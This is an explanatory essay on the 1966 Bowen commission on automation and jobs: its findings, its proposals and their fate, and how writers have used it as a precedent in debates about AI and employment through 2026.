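# The Bowen commission of 1966 as a precedent in debates about AI and jobs

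## What the commission found and proposed

The Bowen commission, officially the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, was a panel of 14 private citizens that the US Congress created in August 1964 to study automation and its effects on jobs. Its chairman was Howard R. Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa. The panel met for two days a month from January 1965 and published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Its members concluded that weak spending across the economy, rather than the pace of invention, had kept unemployment high since the mid-1950s. People still quote their phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work" in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

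### Why Congress asked

American unemployment averaged about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It then drifted upward, and was higher at each business cycle peak than at the one before. After a recession, it reached 7.1 percent in May 1961. "The Automation Jobless", a *Time* article from that February quoted by Timothy Taylor on the blog Conversable Economist (2014), reported that many labor experts put much of the blame on machines. Those experts worried even more about the years ahead, because the new industries employed comparatively few unskilled workers. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public by the middle of the decade.

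In July 1963 Jacob Javits and eight other senators proposed a presidential commission on automation. Their draft, printed in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (U.S. Senate, 1964), called the readjustment of displaced workers a major national problem, especially because general unemployment was already high. President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his own version of the plan on March 9, 1964 (*Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, 1964). Luther Hodges, his Secretary of Commerce, asked the senators how much unemployment came instead from firms that had failed because they did not adopt new technology.

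Thirteen days after Johnson's letter, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the president the starkest warning, a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee was a group of activists, academics and writers that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. It expected such systems to produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor. It thought this would break the economy's way of distributing what it makes, because most people depend on a job for the money to buy things. If machines take the jobs, displaced workers stop buying, firms cut production, and more workers lose their jobs.

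The signers also distrusted the official figures. They estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work but had none, twice the official count, and that private industry had by its own efforts created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. They proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a right, along with public works, low-cost housing and national planning. The memorandum did not prompt the commission, which Johnson was already planning. In its covering letter, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution praised the spirit behind his plan but predicted that such tactics would fall short.

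In *Public Law 88-444* (1964), the U.S. Congress asked the commission to identify the past and likely effects of technological change, including the kinds of worker displacement to expect "during the next ten years", and to make recommendations to every level of government. The law barred serving officials from membership and required at least four seats to be divided equally between labor and management. President Johnson's appointees included three union leaders (Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers, Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers and Albert Hayes, formerly of the Machinists) and executives from Texas Instruments, Polaroid, IBM and American Electric Power. They also included the economist Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the sociologist Daniel Bell of Columbia University, and Whitney Young, who ran the National Urban League, a civil rights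 organization.

### Displacement and demand

The commissioners began their report by rejecting both the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete and the complacent view that technology posed no serious problems. They distinguished displacement, the loss of particular jobs by particular workers, from the general level of unemployment, the share of the whole labor force that is out of work. Displacement can continue while total employment grows. In their view, technology does much to determine who loses a job, along with changes in taste, location and competition. Aggregate demand, or total spending on goods and services in the economy, determines how many people are unemployed at any one time and how long they stay unemployed.

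An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point during the year, and between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Displacement was most extreme in farming. After the war, output per hour on farms rose 5.7 percent a year while total farm output rose only 1.4 percent a year, and the number of farm owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Over roughly the same period, total U.S. employment rose by more than a fifth.

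To explain the general level, the commission used a piece of accounting. Suppose output per hour, the quantity of goods and services that an hour of work yields, rises by 3 percent. The economy must then sell about 3 percent more just to keep the same number of hours in use. It must sell more again to make room for new entrants to the labor force. If the average worker puts in fewer hours a year, the same work spreads over more people, which eases the requirement a little. Unemployment therefore falls only when

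growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labor force − yearly fall in hours per worker.

The commissioners expected output per hour across the economy to grow over the next decade at about its postwar rate of 2.8 percent a year. They expected the labor force to grow by 1.9 percent a year for five years, and almost as fast after that, as the postwar generation came of age. Hours per worker had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives 4.3 to 4.4 percent, so output had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising.

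That was a high growth rate. Growth had averaged 3.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1965, and the commissioners doubted that the country had ever exceeded that average for long. By their accounting, a return to 3.5 percent would have added nearly a percentage point to the unemployment rate every year. Their optimism depended on policy. They wrote that if unemployment crept up again, the government would be to blame rather than the machines.

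The commission explained the 1950s the same way. Output grew 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but only 2.4 percent from 1953 to 1960, just as the labor force began to grow faster. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. This assumes, as a footnote states, that output per hour would have grown no faster than it actually did. If output per hour had instead grown at the 2.8 percent trend rate used in the formula, the economy of the late 1950s would have needed growth of about 4 percent, and policy would have had to make up a shortfall about four times as large as the commission calculated.

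The commissioners' best evidence was the fall in unemployment during their own term. Congress had cut taxes early in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.1 percent when the law creating the commission passed that August to 4.0 percent when the commissioners finished writing. If new machinery had caused the high unemployment, more spending should not have brought it down while employers kept installing the machinery. The commissioners acknowledged that spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the later part of the fall, but that spending also added to demand.

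The decline also bore on a stronger version of the automation argument, made by Ben Seligman, a signer of the Triple Revolution memorandum. In *Commentary*'s *Automation and the State*, he had argued that growth no longer reached the people who most needed it, since output had risen by as much as 6 percent a year without new jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission's figures, however, show that unemployment among workers who had not gone past the eighth grade fell by 1.7 percentage points during 1965, to 5.9 percent. The rate for high school graduates fell by 0.7 points, to 4.1 percent, and the rate for college graduates, already 1.5 percent, barely changed. These figures cover only one year of a boom, but they suggest that Seligman was wrong about who gained from growth.

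A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made two complaints about the commission's report in December 1966. The first was that the commissioners had avoided the problem of inflation, since extra government spending may raise wages and prices instead of creating jobs. This is a little unfair, because they discussed inflation several times and called unemployment a very costly way to restrain it, but they offered no means of holding down wages and prices beyond training more workers for scarce skills. In the second, more basic complaint, the reviewer compared workers to the roughly 20 million horses that worked in the United States in 1910, before cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. No amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs, but owning shares would have given them an income. The reviewer thought the real issue was how technology divides income between people who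 work for wages and people who own the machines, which the commission's accounting leaves out.

### How fast technology was moving

The demand argument holds only if technology does not advance faster than a government could plausibly make spending grow. The commissioners had no direct measure of technological progress, so they used output per hour, which they conceded also reflects education, health and equipment. In the private economy, output per hour grew at a trend rate of 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and at 3.2 percent between 1947 and 1965. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2 percent growth and in about 24 years at 3 percent, well within a working life. The commissioners thought this was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing.

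The commission concluded that the pace of technological change had increased and might increase further, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely within ten years. The Depression lowered average productivity growth in the earlier period, and farming accounts for much of the later acceleration. Without agriculture, productivity growth rose from 2 percent to 2.5 percent a year.

The commissioners could be fairly confident about the next ten years because inventions took so long to spread. Frank Lynn, in a study for the commission, traced 20 major innovations from the basic discovery to the first commercial product. The average gap was 37 years for those of the early twentieth century, 24 years for those between the wars and 14 years for those after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and also found a lag of about 14 years, with another one to 15 years before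 half the firms in an industry adopted the innovation. The commissioners concluded from these studies that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use and perhaps another five to have much effect on the economy. Anything that would have such an effect by 1976 should therefore already have been visible in 1966. They admitted that so few cases were not conclusive, and they did not try to forecast beyond the decade Congress had set.

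### The labor queue and the proposals

The commission pictured the labor market as a queue to explain why the same groups always seem to be among the unemployed. Workers are lined up in order of their attractiveness to employers, who hire from the front and stop when they have enough people. Demand therefore sets the number left unemployed, and when it rises, employers hire from further back. Their ranking of workers may reflect ability, or prejudice about race, sex or age, and they often use schooling as a rough filter whether or not the job requires it.

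The commissioners used this labor queue to give a different explanation of why unskilled workers were struggling. Between 1952 and 1965, the share of workers with at least four years of high school rose from 43.3 to 57.5 percent. Workers without a diploma had fallen back in the queue largely because so many more people now ranked ahead of them. More education could improve one person's place, but unless demand also grew, that person would only get a job ahead of someone else. This account also led the commissioners to warn that if nonwhite workers kept only their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate.

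The commission's main proposals began with the workers employers were most likely to hire and ended with the least likely. It first called for tax cuts and public spending to bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967. For people employers would still pass over, it wanted the government to act as employer of last resort by offering them public jobs. It suggested spending about $2 billion at first on 500,000 full-time jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. These would pay at least the federal minimum wage, except perhaps for young people. The program would run for five years and grow each year as experience and the labor market allowed. The commission estimated that there was useful work of this kind for 5.3 million people.

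The commissioners recommended a minimum family income for people who could not or should not work. The welfare system of the time cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, in effect a 100 percent tax, and reached fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty. The commissioners asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would give cash to households below a set income and reduce the payment gradually as they earned more, so that working would still raise their total income. Estimates of the yearly cost ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, depending on the minimum Congress chose. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the minimum income was the most radical proposal, and believed that such payments could by themselves make up for whatever share of national income workers lost to machines.

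The commission called for 14 years of free public schooling, with the two years after high school spent at a community college or technical school, and for extra teaching for disadvantaged children from the age of three. It also proposed a national computerized system for matching people to jobs. Any employer could have a terminal on the premises to search the details of job seekers across the country, and job seekers would use the system through an employment agency or a union. Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM, took no part in recommendations that involved computers, because his company sold them.

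### The dissents

All 14 members signed, but some added comments. The union members Beirne, Hayes and Reuther regretted that the report lacked a "tone of urgency", as did Young and the consultant Anna Rosenberg Hoffman. They stressed that productivity growth had risen by more than half since the war, which is true of the private economy as a whole but not if farming is excluded. They saw the obstacles as political. They argued that the country could act fast against a military threat but did not bring the same determination to human needs, and that Black Americans, after 300 years, should not have to wait any longer for the equality that only full employment could bring.

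Philip Sporn of American Electric Power, joined by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, made the opposite complaint, that the report gave technology too little credit. Sporn argued that technology had given Americans the highest and most widely shared standard of living in history. He saw automation as the next step in a 200-year progression, not a "radical departure from past experience". He too wanted vigorous help for displaced workers, partly because it would weaken their resistance to new machines.

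The commission described its argument about demand as a unanimous conviction, but its members disagreed about how much the government should do in response. The three union leaders, with Bell and Young, wanted democratic national planning like that practiced in several Western European countries, because they no longer trusted markets to cope with the pace of change. Sporn objected even to the report's milder idea, a standing body of private citizens to discuss national goals, and called it a denial of "the essence of a free society".

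## The report as reassurance

When Timothy Taylor meets people who think technology is about to wipe out American jobs, he sometimes tells them about the Bowen commission. They usually dismiss the example quickly, he wrote in a 2014 post on Conversable Economist, because they believe modern computing and robotics make the present totally different from the 1960s. Taylor agreed that the technologies differ but thought this missed the point, which was how an economy and its workers adjust to new technology. Americans have had decades of practice at that. Industries have grown in some places and declined in others, and workers have faced constant pressure to learn more, but unemployment has not climbed steadily from decade to decade.

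Taylor conceded that today's technology could be profoundly different, and that nobody can prove otherwise in advance. He was wary of the claim because people have made it before, and it tends to look less plausible after a few years. The automation scare is a strong example. The people who were worried included labor experts and thought the trouble had already begun, but unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the time the commission published its report. Still, a run of wrong predictions is better evidence if someone can explain why the predictions failed.

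### Why machines can raise the demand for workers

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, by the labor economist David Autor (2015), opens with the 1961 *Time* article and the commission, then sets out to explain why two centuries of labor-saving machinery had not put most people out of work. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, even as large numbers of women entered the job market.

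Autor's main answer is complementarity. Most jobs combine several kinds of task, and when a machine makes some of them cheaper, faster or more reliable, it usually raises the value of doing the others well.

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model makes this precise. It describes work in which one bad step ruins the whole product, and is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Suppose a product takes five steps, and sells for $100 if they all go right and for nothing otherwise. A worker does one step. The other four each succeed 80 percent of the time, so all four succeed about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the worker improves from 80 to 90 percent reliability, the average value of the product rises by about $4. Now suppose machines take over the other four steps and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. All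 four then succeed 96 percent of the time, and the same improvement adds almost $10.

The worker's skill is now worth more than twice as much to the employer, but only if there is still a step for the worker to do. If a machine could also do the fifth step just as well and more cheaply, the worker would gain nothing from the reliability of the other four.

Autor's best-known example comes from the economist James Bessen. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and the number of machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. But the number of tellers also rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans, credit cards and investments.

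The numbers are less impressive than they first look. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. A one-third cut in tellers per branch combined with 40 percent more branches leaves about 93 percent as many tellers, so the new branches roughly made up for the jobs lost in the old ones. Autor noted that deregulation had also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the growth. Tellers' share of total employment fell because the labor force grew faster than the number of tellers.

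Autor warned against generalizing from the tellers. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as excavators spread. Even people whose tasks become more valuable may gain little if many others can do the same work. He cited a study of American real estate brokers by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, who found that when house prices rose, enough new brokers entered the business to cancel the whole increase in average earnings.

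The effect on employment also depends on how much more people buy. Farms became much more productive, but households did not want proportionally more food, and they now spend a smaller share of their income on it. In health care, by contrast, better technology has come with rising spending. Money that people save on food can still create jobs elsewhere, such as in restaurants and hair salons. Autor calculated that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people would not want to, which suggests that their wants have grown with their incomes. In a 2021 piece for GovAI, a research group on AI policy at Oxford, he called new kinds of work perhaps the most profound effect of all. A century earlier, television networks, air travel and the computer industry did not exist.

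None of this guarantees good jobs. From 1940 to 1980, farm work's share of total employment fell by almost four percentage points each decade, while the share in professional, technical and managerial work rose by three. After that, the middle of the job market shrank. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Between 1999 and 2007, real wages fell in roughly the bottom 15 percent of jobs, ranked by 1979 pay. Autor did not expect the middle to keep shrinking indefinitely, but he wrote that no "fundamental economic law" ensures that every adult can earn a living.

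Autor thought that if machines ever made human labor superfluous, the problem would be how to share the wealth, but he did not believe this was close. In 1966 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems, which he saw as problems of scarcity. Half a century later, Autor judged that the evidence favored Simon.

### The sentence after the quotation

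Autor quoted page 9 of the commission's report and stopped at the words "technology eliminates jobs, not work". In its next sentence, the commission called it "the continuous obligation of economic policy" to make purchasing power and demand grow in step with the economy's capacity to produce. Otherwise, the commissioners warned, the gains from technology would go to waste in idle capacity, unemployment and deprivation. Taylor's post includes both sentences. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also noticed how much the commission emphasized government spending and taxes as ways to maintain full employment.

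Autor acknowledged the role of demand by quoting the commission's statement that it is by far the most important influence on how many people are unemployed. Still, someone who read only his essay would learn that the commission found no threat to employment from automation, but not that this conclusion depended on what the government did. His evidence on demand shows that household spending has largely kept pace with income over a century, while the commissioners were explaining why spending had fallen short for most of a decade. Both can be true, because a shortfall of seven or eight years can keep people out of work for a long time and still hardly show in a century of data.

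Autor took his account of the commission's proposals from a newspaper in St. Joseph, Michigan, which listed "a guaranteed minimum income for each family". The commissioners were more cautious in the detailed chapter of their report, where they wanted Congress to introduce a negative income tax only in stages and only "if found feasible". The newspaper's wording had some basis in a summary of their recommendations, which Taylor quoted. There the commissioners said that a floor under family income should guarantee economic security, but they still meant the broader payments for families "unable to provide for themselves".

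### A longer history

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) offered similar reassurance in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Their history mainly covers the period from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression. They do not mention the Bowen commission in the text or the reference list, so their article is not evidence about it.

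The three economists found that the same worries keep returning. People have feared that machines would, at least for a time, take jobs and increase inequality. In the nineteenth century they also worried because factory labor seemed degrading, and more recently because a life without work might be. At other times, they have worried that invention was running out and that growth would stop. Those who fear for jobs and those who fear for growth cannot easily both be right, since the first group expects technology to do too much and the second expects it to do too little.

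David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of his day, changed his mind in 1821 and concluded that replacing workers with machinery often hurt them. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the feared large-scale technological unemployment never arrived. Early nineteenth-century machines could do only a limited range of human tasks, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products and industries that economists of the time had mostly failed to foresee. The children of handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators.

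Mokyr and colleagues expected something similar to happen again, partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each worker or machine does the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 legal summaries or cook four meals, while a person can write one summary or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five summaries for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a summary. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the person to cook. For this reason, Mokyr and colleagues called it nonsensical to imagine computers with a comparative advantage in everything.

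A person can have a useful task and still not earn a living from it. If anyone can rent the machine in this example for $40 an hour, its meals cost $10 each, and a person who cooks two meals an hour can earn at most $20. If the rent falls to $4, that maximum falls to $2. Mokyr and colleagues saw that pay could be a problem, and thought the government might have to supplement some workers' wages and perhaps provide more people with food, housing, education and health care.

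The Industrial Revolution is also less reassuring if we look at the people who lived through it rather than their descendants. After 1815, factories quickly wiped out the small workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters. The real incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. The historian Charles Feinstein estimated that British wages grew by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 percent a year. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledged that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

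They even found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, because earlier machines could not read, reason or make quick decisions. They still concluded that permanent mass unemployment was highly unlikely. That conclusion rests on comparative advantage and on products nobody has thought of yet, so it goes beyond what the historical record alone could support.

### Reassurance in 2026

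Recent writers often make the same kind of argument without using the commission. Sean Higgins's *Don't Panic* (2026), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, mentions neither the commission nor the automation scare of the 1960s. His examples are farming, the automobile and the 1980s. Between 1979 and 1989, manufacturing employment fell from 19.5 million to 17.9 million, but unemployment also fell, from 5.9 to 5.3 percent, even as the working-age population grew by 21.5 million. Higgins accepts that AI is unlike any earlier technology but still expects the economy to adapt, partly because of these precedents and partly because he sees limits in what AI can do.

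The commission's views conflict with Higgins's policy advice. He wants governments to let private industry work through the disruption, and quotes Ronald Reagan's advice to bureaucrats: "Don't just do something! Stand there!" The commissioners thought government inaction had led to the high unemployment of the 1950s.

*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, compares displacement to sore muscles after a workout, describing it as a temporary symptom of progress that hurts workers and communities. The comparison depends on a quick recovery, which the British weavers did not get.

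An undated article on the history site Bunk mentions Johnson's 14-member commission and likens the postwar fear of automation to the present fear of AI. Will Rinehart's Senate testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), draws a narrower lesson, that older technologies spread slowly. Farmers in the Wheat Belt took up tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s and did not finish until the 1940s. The commission reasoned similarly about how slowly inventions spread. If AI spreads as slowly, workers will have more time to adjust, though what jobs they will find would still be unknown.

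### What the failed predictions prove

The record should make people skeptical of anyone who predicts the end of work by a particular date. Mokyr and colleagues recall that in 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a forecast that by 2025 as little as 2 percent of the world's labor force could produce everything people needed. Higgins adds the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because computers would do better within five years. Radiologists are still in demand and well paid.

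Some of the old predictions were wrong at the time, but the jobs they concerned did decline later. In 1961 *Time* reported that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs. Autor's figures show that clerical and sales work kept growing as a share of employment until about 1980, then fell sharply. According to the article on Bunk, *Fortune* predicted in 1946 that the factory worker would soon be obsolete. American manufacturing employment did not peak until 1979, but it has since fallen to 12.5 million. Autor attributes part of the later decline to imports from China, so it does not fully bear out *Fortune*'s prediction. Still, it would have been premature to declare these fears refuted in 1970.

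Predictions of mass unemployment have failed so far, but we can learn little from those failures about whether machines will one day be able to do almost everything people can do, at lower cost. Even if that day is coming, the predictions would keep failing until it arrived. Reassurance has to rest on the reasons they failed, above all that machines left people with plenty of valuable things to do, and someone has to check whether those reasons still apply. The commissioners were careful to limit their optimism to the next ten years, and they wrote that it was beyond their knowledge whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone.

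The 1960s are also not evidence that an economy adapts without help. Private industry by itself created few of the nonfarm jobs added between 1957 and 1963. Ben Seligman reported in Commentary that governments had created 46 percent of them by hiring people directly, and that government purchases accounted for another 19 percent. Seligman used these figures against people who denied that automation was destroying jobs, but they fit the commission's explanation at least as well, since private employers had little reason to hire while spending was weak. Public money paid for about two-thirds of the new jobs even before the tax cut of 1964 and the war in Vietnam added to demand. Nobody knows how employment would have fared without that money.

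## The report as a case for government action

The commissioners expected the economy to need public money. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had the Bureau of Labor Statistics project employment in 1975 on the assumption that officials would not let demand grow slowly again. The bureau projected 17.7 million additional nonfarm wage and salary jobs, of which 5.2 million, or 29 percent, would be in federal, state and local government and only 2.5 million in manufacturing.

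Some writers therefore read the report as an argument for action. *Guaranteed Income? 14th Grade?* (Prout 2023), the article excerpted on Bunk, calls the recommendations radical and suggests that AI may require something equally bold. On this view, people who quote the commission's calm view of machines but leave out its recommendations are misusing the report. This criticism does not apply to Timothy Taylor, for example, whose post on Conversable Economist also discussed the long list of recommendations and remarked on how many of the topics were still current 50 years later.

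### How far the calm depended on the program

The commissioners made their optimism conditional on public policy. They saw no sign that technological change would speed up by more than growing demand could offset, "given adequate public policies". They admitted that the growth this required was unprecedented in American history, although other industrial countries had achieved it.

It is harder to show that the commissioners' optimism depended on their whole program. Their employment forecast required only sufficient total spending. The public jobs and the income floor were for people whom even a boom would not help, and the commissioners wrote that those unable to work were "not necessarily victims of technological progress". They included this help partly because technology had made the country rich enough to provide it, and described their concern as "for economic progress, not fear of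 technological change". So presenting the minimum income as the commission's answer to automation is also a misreading. Prout's phrase "a basic income for all families" overstates the proposal, because the commissioners recommended a floor under family income with payments only to families in need.

The commissioners wanted their program whether unemployment was high or low. Bowen wrote in his introduction that the basic recommendations had not changed, even though unemployment had fallen and he expected the war in Vietnam to keep it falling.

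The commission also assumed that a government could keep total spending at the right level. The economist Wassily Leontief, reviewing the report for The New York Review of Books, doubted this because of the risk of inflation. The Johnson administration was relying on a voluntary guideline limiting wage increases to 3.2 percent a year, and many new contracts already exceeded it. Leontief's objection looks stronger after the 1970s than in 1966. In 1974 consumer prices rose by 11 percent while unemployment climbed, so a government that spent more to create jobs risked making inflation worse.

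People who agree that growth comes first can still want very different things from government. *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) uses an earlier precedent, a congressional subcommittee's report on automation whose first recommendation was a healthy, growing economy. Frazier argues that new technology does lasting damage mainly when opportunities are shrinking, as in the recessions of the early 1980s and 1990s. This argument resembles the Bowen commission's, but Frazier's remedies include faster permits and simpler rules for small businesses, along with tax incentives, public investment and training.

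### What became of the proposals

The commissioners wanted unemployment to be 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967, but it was still about 3.9 percent then. It did not fall to 3.4 percent until 1968, with the help of war spending.

The income floor came close to becoming law. In early 1968 Johnson appointed another commission, under the businessman Ben Heineman, to study the incomes of poor Americans. In November 1969 its members proposed a universal negative income tax, run and paid for by the federal government, according to the abstract of the *Heineman Commission Proposal*. The Kerner commission, which Johnson had created after the riots of 1967, had recommended a guaranteed income in 1968.

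President Richard Nixon announced his own version, the Family Assistance Plan, three months before Heineman's commission reported. It would have paid $1,600 a year to a poor family of four. The House passed the bill 243 to 155 in 1970, but Russell Long, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, obstructed it and it never reached the Senate floor, according to Guerra-Pujol's *Guaranteed Income* (2020). Many liberals thought the payment was too low, and many conservatives thought the plan cost too much. The economist Milton Friedman, who had popularized the negative income tax, withdrew his support because the plan left most existing welfare programs in place. A final attempt failed in 1972, and Nixon dropped the plan in 1974, according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*.

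Meanwhile, the government was testing the idea. From 1968, researchers randomly assigned poor families to receive a negative income tax or to join a comparison group, first in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and later in rural Iowa and North Carolina and in Gary, Seattle and Denver. They mainly wanted to know how much less people would work. Husbands who received payments reduced their hours modestly, and wives reduced theirs by a larger proportion. Most of the results came too late to affect the votes on Nixon's plan.

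Congress enacted narrower measures. In 1972 it created a federal minimum income for people who were old, blind or disabled, and in 1975 it introduced a tax credit that tops up low wages. The credit pays nothing to people without earnings, so the two laws together did not provide the general minimum income the commissioners wanted.

There is little sign that the Bowen commission brought any of this about. Guerra-Pujol traces Nixon's plan to Friedman, and suggests that a letter of May 1968, in which more than 1,200 economists called for income guarantees, may have started the process that led to it. Remapping Debate identifies the Kerner commission as the first presidential commission to recommend a guaranteed income. The Bowen commissioners had taken the idea from Friedman and other economists, including James Tobin, who helped write the 1968 letter.

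The proposal for public service employment got further. In 1971 Nixon accepted the Emergency Employment Act because the jobs would be temporary and the law would expire after two years. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 almost failed because the White House opposed its funding for public jobs. Congress expanded the jobs program as unemployment rose, and by 1978 it supported more than 700,000 jobs, compared with the 500,000 the commissioners had wanted at the start. Congress ended the program in the early 1980s, under President Ronald Reagan.

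The program only partly followed the commission's proposal. The commissioners wanted a permanent commitment to people at the back of the labor queue, even in prosperous years, while Congress used the program largely to fight recessions. They also wanted safeguards to stop employers from replacing existing workers with subsidized ones. Critics later complained that cities were using federal money to pay people they would have employed anyway. In 1975 even Arthur Burns, the conservative chairman of the Federal Reserve, called for the government to become the employer of last resort, but at 10 percent below the minimum wage, less than the commissioners had wanted to pay.

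Congress did not adopt several other recommendations, including providing 14 years of free schooling for everyone, ending state administration of the public employment offices, and asking the Federal Reserve banks to lead economic development in their regions. Prout writes that the commission's proposals were "ultimately shelved", which is fair for most of them but not for the public jobs.

### The forecast for 1975

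The commission projected that if unemployment was 3 percent, 88.7 million people would be employed in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later counted 85.8 million, about 3 percent fewer than projected, and unemployment averaged 8.5 percent. The true gap was a little smaller, because the commission counted workers aged 14 and over, while the later figures count only those aged 16 and over.

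The projection was much less accurate for unemployment. Employment of 88.7 million at 3 percent unemployment implies a labor force of 91.4 million, with 2.7 million people out of work. The actual labor force was 93.8 million, and 7.9 million people were out of work, 5.2 million more than the projection implied. About 2.9 million of that difference came from lower employment than projected, and the other 2.3 million came from a larger labor force than expected.

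Much of the shortfall came from the recession that began in November 1973, as oil prices soared. Factories employed about 20.2 million people in 1973, already more than the 19.7 million projected for 1975. (The industry definitions of the time gave higher totals than today's.) They shed nearly 2 million jobs in the next two years, then regained them all by 1979. Employers probably wouldn't have refilled those jobs so quickly if new machines had permanently replaced the workers. A burst of automation should also have made output per hour grow faster, but output per hour fell in 1974.

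The recession was only part of the explanation. Unemployment never fell to 3 percent, the rate the commissioners had adopted only as a basis for their projections. It was 3.5 percent in 1969, the best year of the period, and averaged 4.9 percent in 1973. Employment passed the projected 88.7 million in 1976, one year late. The commissioners' forecast of technology's effects held up fairly well, but their assumption about demand did not. They had warned against "wartime prosperity yielding to peacetime unemployment", which is roughly what happened.

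The commission had also warned that unemployment among nonwhite workers would be about two and a half times the national rate if their access to better jobs kept improving at its recent pace. In 1975 it was only 1.6 times the national rate, but the national rate was so high that about 14 percent of nonwhite workers were unemployed. With a national rate of 3 percent, the ratio the commission warned of would have meant 7.5 percent.

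The number of jobs came close to the forecast without a general income floor, which could suggest that the program was unnecessary. But federal, state and local governments employed 14.7 million people in 1975, almost exactly as many as the commission had projected. The record is weak evidence of what would have happened with less public hiring, and it does not show that the income floor would have created more jobs.

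### After the debate had faded

In a 2020 essay, a writer for The American Interest argued that the country stopped worrying about automation too soon. The debate ended almost as soon as the commission reported. Unemployment was low, and Vietnam and civil rights took over public attention. By 1972, when *The Limits to Growth* appeared, people were more worried about pollution and scarce resources than about machines. According to the essay, automation began to do serious damage to American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when hardly anyone was still discussing it and politicians found it easier to blame Japan.

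A paper by the Government of Canada (1979) placed the commission in a "business as usual school" that had drowned out the earlier warnings. The label is odd, since the commission wanted a large program of public jobs, but it may describe what many readers took from the report.

The essay's timing is questionable if we count only jobs. Its author concedes that the number of factory jobs began to fall outright only around 2000, and that some economists attribute most of the losses to trade and outsourcing. Productivity across the economy has generally grown by 2 percent a year or less since the 1960s, which does not suggest that machines were replacing people unusually fast. The case is stronger for manufacturing, where productivity grew by close to 3 percent a year, and for wages. After the mid-1970s, pay rose more for workers at the top and bottom than for those in the middle, whose jobs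 were easier to automate.

The commissioners were poorly placed to foresee the change in wages because they looked only ten years ahead and concentrated on how many people would have jobs rather than on how pay would be divided. The standing body of citizens they had suggested, which was also meant to monitor social trends, might have noticed the change, but someone in power would still have had to listen.

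### The commissions of 2026

Congress is again considering a commission of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, would create a commission on the economic effects of AI. MeriTalk (2026) reported that California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House a month later. Jacobs said that young people were terrified of losing their prospects to AI, and that Congress needed to find out whether their fears were well founded. The bill's deadlines would begin only once it became law.

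Two think tanks, the center-right American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the center-left Urban Institute, launched a private effort, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026), on June 11. Its co-chairs are Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic secretary of commerce, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House.

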